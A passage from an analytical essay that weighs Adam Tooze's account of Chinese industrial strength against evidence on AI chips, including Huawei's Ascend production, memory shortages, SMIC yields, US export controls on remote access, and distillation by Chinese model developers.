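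In a 2009 paper that Tooze quotes, Robinson himself argued that industrial policy works when those in power either want industrialisation to succeed or have political reasons to make it succeed, which fits China rather well. Acemoglu conceded that China's investment in AI and electric vehicles had posed "a bit of a challenge" to the theory. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Acemoglu (2025) wrote of a Chinese startup "beating Big Tech at its own game".

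### What Tooze has said about chips and DeepSeek

None of these essays mentions Ascend, SMIC or the Big Fund. Tooze brings chips into his account of Chinese manufacturing only once, in *Whither China?*, where he wrote that China's is the only economy equipped to make "virtually anything", including microchips, clothing fabrics and military aircraft. He offered no evidence about the microchips and did not say which kinds he meant. Tooze invites readers to extend his account from solar panels and cars to AI accelerators by describing Chinese manufacturing as a single system of suppliers, engineers and technical schools, but he does not argue for that step in these essays.

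Tooze's essay *Red AI*, which began as a language exercise, describes censorship on DeepSeek. He asked ChatGPT to translate a passage from Mao's Little Red Book on the need for a revolutionary party. It translated the passage, explained the grammar and, at his request, wrote Maoist slogans for China and the United States. When he gave DeepSeek the same passage, it briefly displayed a translation, then replaced it with a polite suggestion to change the subject. Tooze found this absurd in a Chinese product, though he still thought DeepSeek "a wonderful tool for language learning". The essay does not discuss how DeepSeek trained its models or which chips it used.

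### His reservations

Tooze admires Chinese industry, but not the whole economy. In *Whither China?* he described nearly five years of trauma in real estate and a sudden fall in annual growth, from an average of 7.7 percent in the 2010s to about 5 percent. The slowdown hit a generation whose families had paid heavily for education on the promise of a better life. University enrolment rose from about 2.3 million in 1990 to 45 million in 2020, and many graduates now struggle to find the work they trained for. He warned that people in their twenties could become a "lost generation".

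He was equally worried about deflation. When prices fall, debts become harder to repay, companies put off investment and consumers wait for further cuts. The usual remedy is to give households more money to spend. Beijing instead talked about restraining "excessive" competition among companies such as BYD. The industrial success that Tooze admires contributes to the problem, because very productive factories push prices down further when households spend too little. In 2025 he visited a vast, empty conference centre in Tianjin, where exhausted delivery drivers had collapsed on the ramps outside. The visit made him more open to the economist Michael Pettis's view that China invests far too much.

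Tooze's political reservations are mainly about Xinjiang and Tibet. He noted in *Slouching towards (Red-Green) utopia* that producers of polysilicon, the raw material for solar panels, expanded in Xinjiang from 2016, during the crackdown on the Uyghurs, and that evidence of forced labour later drew Western attention. He sees the dams in Tibet as both a source of electricity and an assertion of Beijing's power over the territory. He also wrote that the party's green programme had silenced independent environmental activism.

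Tooze quoted the scholar Hong Zhang on two dams to show how far debate in China has narrowed. When the national legislature voted on the Three Gorges project in 1992, 177 deputies opposed it and 664 abstained. A hydropower scheme in Tibet, planned to have three times the capacity of Three Gorges, is going ahead without a vote in the legislature. In this case, the same power that lets the state build quickly also lets it silence objectors. Tooze does not conclude that the West should confront China over this, but he criticises supporters of the energy transition who celebrate Chinese solar power and keep quiet about the politics.

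### Whether an unfree state can lead in AI

Di Guo and Chenggang Xu, two scholars at Stanford, argue in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026) that China's politics will hold back its technology. In their view, a party-state can concentrate resources and produce a single triumph, as the Soviet Union did with Sputnik and China did with DeepSeek, but an industrial revolution needs a long series of disruptive inventions that build on one another. These require independent courts, secure property, investors who take risks, and customers with money. The Communist Party controls the courts, banks and universities, and commands even private companies. It also holds resources that would otherwise raise household income, so demand stays weak, and high unemployment gives companies less reason to automate.

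Guo and Xu put the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. They also report that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, while China's leading models each had between 10 and 150 million a month. They partly blame American export restrictions for China's shortage of computing power, so party rule is not the only cause of that gap.

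Tooze agrees with Guo and Xu about weak demand and falling prices but not about the cause. He compares China's position to that of Europe and America in the early twentieth century, when mass production required mass consumption, and he thinks better economic policy could bring about a similar change in China. Guo and Xu see the party as the cause, so they think policy cannot fix the problem while the party rules as it does. Beijing's reluctance to support households is some evidence for their view.

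But their historical claims are too strong. They write that no industrial revolution has emerged outside advanced democratic capitalism, but Britain was far from a democracy when the first one began, and imperial Germany, a leader in the second, was not a democracy either. They also call deflation incompatible with any industrial revolution, although prices fell for much of the late nineteenth century while steel, electricity and chemicals transformed the leading economies.

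According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, Xu had predicted that censorship would keep Chinese language models from approaching the level of ChatGPT, but then DeepSeek released R1. Tooze's experiment suggests one reason the prediction failed. The model's translation of Mao appeared before a refusal replaced it, so the model could do the task, and the censorship seems to have acted on the finished answer.

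The political scientist Jennifer Lind offers an explanation of Chinese innovation that Tooze's essays lack. Censorship and repression stifle invention, but free movement and open information may strengthen a dictator's opponents. In *How China achieved innovation without freedom*, Lind (2025) argues that Beijing escaped this dilemma through "smart authoritarianism", partly by learning from Singapore. The party made censorship subtle enough for most people to get used to, selectively opened universities and private business, and spent heavily on research. Most of DeepSeek's engineers trained in China. When control began to hurt, the party loosened it, as it did after 2023 with the technology companies it had cracked down on since 2020.

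China now ranks tenth in the Global Innovation Index, ahead of Japan, Germany and France. Lind expects democracies to remain able to compete, and she does not claim that autocracies innovate better. Her argument refutes the view that an unfree country can only copy, a view Tooze attacks in his essay on the Nobel prize. But it does not establish his larger claim, in the conversation with Kuo, that China has dethroned the West as the main force in world development.

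### The cost of waste

Other critics accept that Chinese industrial policy produces results but question the cost. Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Zahur examined this in *China's Industrial Policy* (2019), a study of shipbuilding that Chartbook has circulated. They used data on shipyards around the world and a model of how companies enter the industry, invest, produce and leave. They found that Chinese support in the 2000s greatly increased investment and China's share of the world market, but also drew in too many small producers and left yards idle. Subsidies for production and investment could be justified if the aim was market share, but money that helped new companies enter was wasted. The government would have done better to support the more productive yards and to spend more in slumps than in booms.

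The electric car industry has some of the same problems. Echowall's *Will China's Electric Vehicle Industry Face Its Own Evergrande Moment?* cited an estimate from March 2025 that the industry was using only 51 percent of its capacity. Of 78 active carmakers in 2024, 31 made fewer than 5,000 vehicles a month.

Tooze acknowledges China's subsidies, and told Kuo in June 2026 that its support for electric vehicles was "indisputable". But he tends to find the spending reasonable. When CSIS estimated that the state had spent more than $125 billion on the sector between 2009 and 2021, Tooze (2023), in *Top Links 257*, calculated that this was less than $10 billion a year and added, "Pretty good bang per buck!" In his solar essay he conceded that underused factories consume real resources and hold down Chinese living standards, but argued that the world needs the panels. That argument is weaker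 for ships or cars, where spare capacity has no comparable benefit for the climate.

The shipbuilding study therefore supports his claim that China succeeds in building industries, but weakens his claim that it does so cheaply. A government seeking self-reliance may accept a poor financial return. The finding about new entrants is more awkward for Beijing, because local governments have made the same mistake in chips. Wuhan, for example, backed Hongxin, a new foundry company that failed. The Big Fund has backed both established producers such as SMIC and new entrants such as the memory maker YMTC, which was founded in 2016 with the fund as one of its first shareholders.

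## The case against Tooze, and what the evidence on chips and AI shows

China's record in solar panels and cars may be a poor guide to AI chips. Chris McGuire makes one of the most detailed arguments for this view in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire spent a decade as a State Department civil servant and worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council. He was responding to Jensen Huang and others who present Huawei as a serious rival to Nvidia, not to Tooze, whose essays on Chinese industry contain no chip forecast to compare with McGuire's.

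### McGuire's arithmetic

McGuire argues that AI depends on total computing power, which is the performance of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. In late 2025 he estimated that Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's. Based on the two companies' published plans, he expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei would then have to make far more chips than Nvidia to match its total computing power. McGuire tested an "aggressive" case in which Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even in that case, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent.

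In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a podcast interview from the same autumn, McGuire accepted that China had mastered one industry after another. He expected chips to be harder because China cannot buy the most important tools, which he called "the most complicated machines on earth". The other obstacle was memory, which he thought was Huawei's tightest constraint. The host, Jordan Schneider, added that Chinese solar and car companies had faced weak or uninterested Western rivals, whereas investors everywhere are investing heavily in Nvidia and TSMC. Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips every year instead of every two years.

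Huawei's history supports McGuire on the tools. The first Ascend 910, which TSMC made, was on paper the world's most powerful AI chip in 2019. Huawei fell behind after it lost access to TSMC.

McGuire's production figures have held up less well than his conclusion. He described 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, but the research group Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026, halfway between McGuire's median and aggressive cases. The extra chips add little to Huawei's share, however. Epoch AI puts the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, close to what McGuire's aggressive case predicted.

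The contrast with solar is also too broad, because parts of the chip industry resemble solar. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group study, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) reported that China's share of world production of older chips rose from about 17 percent in 2015 to 40 percent in 2025. China depended entirely on foreign memory in 2015, but by early 2026 YMTC had 13 percent of the world market for flash storage, and CXMT had more than 16 percent of capacity for DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. Flash storage needs little advanced lithography, and YMTC reportedly gets over half its tools from Chinese suppliers. China has done well where it can get the machines, so McGuire's point about tools explains more than a general claim that chips are different from solar.

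### Making up for weaker chips

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's GB200 system links 72 chips in one rack, so Huawei uses 5.3 times as many. If each Nvidia chip is at most five times as powerful as Huawei's, the ratio McGuire gives for Nvidia's best chips, the Huawei system has at least 7 percent more total performance on paper. But it needs 2.5 times as much energy for the same amount of computing, according to Goujon and colleagues, so it must draw at least 2.7 times as much power.

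| | Nvidia GB200 rack | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 |
| Total performance on paper (Nvidia = 1) | 1 | at least 1.07 |
| Power (Nvidia = 1) | 1 | at least 2.7 |

China can afford the extra electricity that Huawei's hardware needs. For every megawatt an Nvidia installation uses, a Huawei installation needs another 1.5 megawatts to do the same work. At $80 per megawatt-hour, the highest price in the Rhodium study, the extra power costs about $1 million a year, roughly the price of 26 Nvidia B300 chips. Goujon and colleagues concluded that even with inefficient hardware, China will have enough power to match American computing capacity in 2030. Tooze knows energy better than any other part of the contest, and here the evidence supports his high opinion of China's capacity. The inefficiency matters more for exports, since many foreign buyers are short of power.

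The chips themselves are a larger expense. Epoch AI calculated that a B300 can do 6.75 times as much low-precision arithmetic as Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950. It put the B300's price at roughly $40,000 and assumed $20,000 for the better version of the 950. At those prices, matching the arithmetic of one B300 would cost about $135,000 in Ascends. Huawei compares better when memory speed is the limit, as it often is when a finished model generates text. On that measure, the two chips may offer the same value for money.

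Huawei's chips also perform less well in practice than their specifications suggest. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C delivers about 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's older H100, although its specifications are close to the H100's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's next system, due at the end of 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips, but they cannot all communicate at full speed at once because data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that may become congested. Huawei has not published measurements of how much this reduces performance.

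A leading Chinese model trained entirely on Ascends, at a cost its developer could afford, would be strong evidence for Tooze's view. Repeated failures like R2 would favour McGuire's, and so far the evidence on training supports him. Huawei may be moving faster than he expected, though. McGuire did not expect a Huawei chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei now plans to have the 960DT ready in the first quarter of that year. Even if Huawei keeps to its plans, Epoch AI expects its chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

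### Wafers, yield and memory

Goujon and colleagues estimated that TSMC's capacity below 7nm is more than eleven times the 7nm capacity of SMIC and Huawei. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips also fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's best process.

Outsiders do not know SMIC's yield on AI chips, meaning the share that work. Rhodium calculated that China could make enough processors for 1.2 million Ascends in 2027 if yields are very poor and a quarter of its 7nm capacity goes to AI. With a 50 percent yield and half the capacity, the figure is more than six million. McGuire assumed yields of 30 and 10 percent. The journal American Affairs described yields as often low and inconsistent because SMIC is pushing its DUV machines beyond their intended limits.

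Huawei's designs point to the same problem. The 910C contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yield. If defects were scattered randomly and 30 percent of the larger pieces worked, about 48 percent of the smaller ones would. The smaller pieces leave the 950 with less computing power than the 910C.

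Memory currently limits output more than processors do. Chinese companies built up more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. Its median estimate of Ascend production in 2026 depends on four sources of memory:

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, available in China |
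| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The total of 1.5 million chips has the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s. Only about one Ascend in six uses Chinese HBM, and even that estimate may be too high. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source.

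Chinese memory companies have money to expand. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was seven times that of a year earlier, partly because a worldwide shortage had raised prices (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Huawei also plans to present an HBM design with twice the density of data connections in the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce (TechNode, 2026, *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix*), but a design doesn't show whether a Chinese factory can make millions of these chips.

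Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei's output in 2030 would reach 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's likely output in 2028. That would be at least a twelvefold increase in two years, and Nvidia's output will presumably have grown by 2030 too.

Nvidia's worldwide output is a high standard for a country that mainly wants to supply itself. Schneider raised this with McGuire, who replied that China's own demand is enormous and growing faster than its production. The sceptics have the stronger case on quantity for now, but a fairer test of self-reliance will come in 2027, after the foreign memory has run out. Continued growth in Ascend production using Chinese HBM would support Tooze's view, and a fall would support the sceptics.

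The best evidence on the other side is the growth of Chinese toolmakers. Foreign companies still have about three-quarters of China's market for chipmaking equipment. But over seven quarters from mid-2024, sales by the five leading Chinese toolmakers grew at an annual rate of 36 percent, while those of the top five foreign companies in China shrank by 3 percent. Naura, which makes nearly every kind of tool except lithography machines, overtook Tokyo Electron and the American company KLA in China at the end of 2025. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, could soon test this progress. It would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies servicing restricted machines already in Chinese plants.

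### Huawei's place in the state's plans

*China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study by the Berlin think tank MERICS, found that the heaviest state support in China's AI industry goes to chips. Beijing leaves software frameworks, the standard toolkits for building models, to large technology companies such as Huawei and Baidu. Model developers get less direct help, such as local government vouchers that cover 20 to 50 percent of startups' computing costs. Shenzhen's voucher program is the most generous, offering up to 500 million yuan a year in total.

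AI models have therefore come closest to the American frontier with the least direct support. The money for chips was not necessarily wasted, since chips cost far more to develop and face much stricter foreign controls. But models are a better match than chips for Tooze's account of solar power, in which private companies competed fiercely and Beijing set the general direction.

Huawei dominates China's chip industry. MERICS put it at the head of a "national team" of chip companies and reported that it could use as much as 70 percent of SMIC's manufacturing capacity. Its investment arm buys into companies throughout the supply chain, often alongside a fund owned by the city of Shenzhen. Rival designers such as Cambricon have to compete for the rest of SMIC's 7nm output. American Affairs called Huawei's role "both indispensable and controversial" and reported that other companies are wary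 of its growing power. Giving scarce wafers to the strongest designer makes sense in a shortage, but it weakens the kind of competition that helped make Chinese solar panels cheap. Solar, Tooze's best example, is therefore less reassuring about chips than it seems.

### Where Chinese models get their computing power

The best Chinese models are only some months behind the American frontier, although American companies spent ten times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023. Goujon and colleagues attributed the narrow gap in model performance to better algorithms, evasion of export controls, distillation, and loopholes in the American rules. Of these, only better algorithms are a domestic achievement of the kind Beijing means by self-reliance.

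Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody has published a measurement that settles the question. If the official is right, the case for Chinese independence is much weaker, because a company that distills a stronger model needs someone else to build that model first.

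Dependence on foreign chips is easier to document. Nvidia sold more than a million H20s in China in 2024, while Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips. Washington has since resumed approvals, and in six months it approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China, according to a House committee cited in a Reuters headline of 19 November 2026 that CFR lists. If all of them were H200s, they would have slightly more computing power than all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. But the approved chips may not all be delivered, especially while Beijing discourages purchases.

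Chinese developers also depend on rented American chips, which Washington restricted in November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies based in China. The rule also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, but exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Chip shipments to five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now need a licence, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

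Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. By Epoch AI's figures, this is about 220 B300 chips, or three Nvidia racks. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how many it approves.

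Rhodium Group estimated the consequences in December 2026 by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. If Washington takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent through American cloud providers, the American lead would peak at sevenfold in 2027, then fall to fivefold or threefold by 2030, depending on how well Chinese chipmaking does. Strict enforcement and an end to H200 sales would raise the 2027 lead from sixfold to twelvefold. Washington could therefore close the channels that supply roughly half the computing power Chinese companies could otherwise use that year.

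Under strict enforcement, the lead in 2030 would be seventeenfold if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only fivefold if it grows quickly. A lead near fivefold would be strong evidence for Tooze, since China would have replaced most of what it lost, while one near seventeenfold would show that China's models had depended on foreign computing power. Rhodium thinks Washington will probably settle on something short of strict enforcement, which would make the outcome harder to interpret.

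### Wei Shaojun's other route

Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, argued that China's chip industry should stop trying to follow Nvidia in a speech that became Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025). According to the magazine's summary, he accepts that China's large models depend heavily on American chips and that the United States leads in advanced manufacturing. But as transistors become harder to shrink, he expects progress to come more from the design of chips and whole systems. He says China could build large computing platforms from less advanced chips and look for alternatives to deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. He also acknowledges that China is still weak in original, foundational research.

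CloudMatrix is an early version of the first idea. Huawei's next step is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits so that more transistors fit into the same area without a finer manufacturing process. The first Ascend to use it is due in 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack circuits in 2028, with much denser layers, so the technique alone is unlikely to let Huawei catch up.
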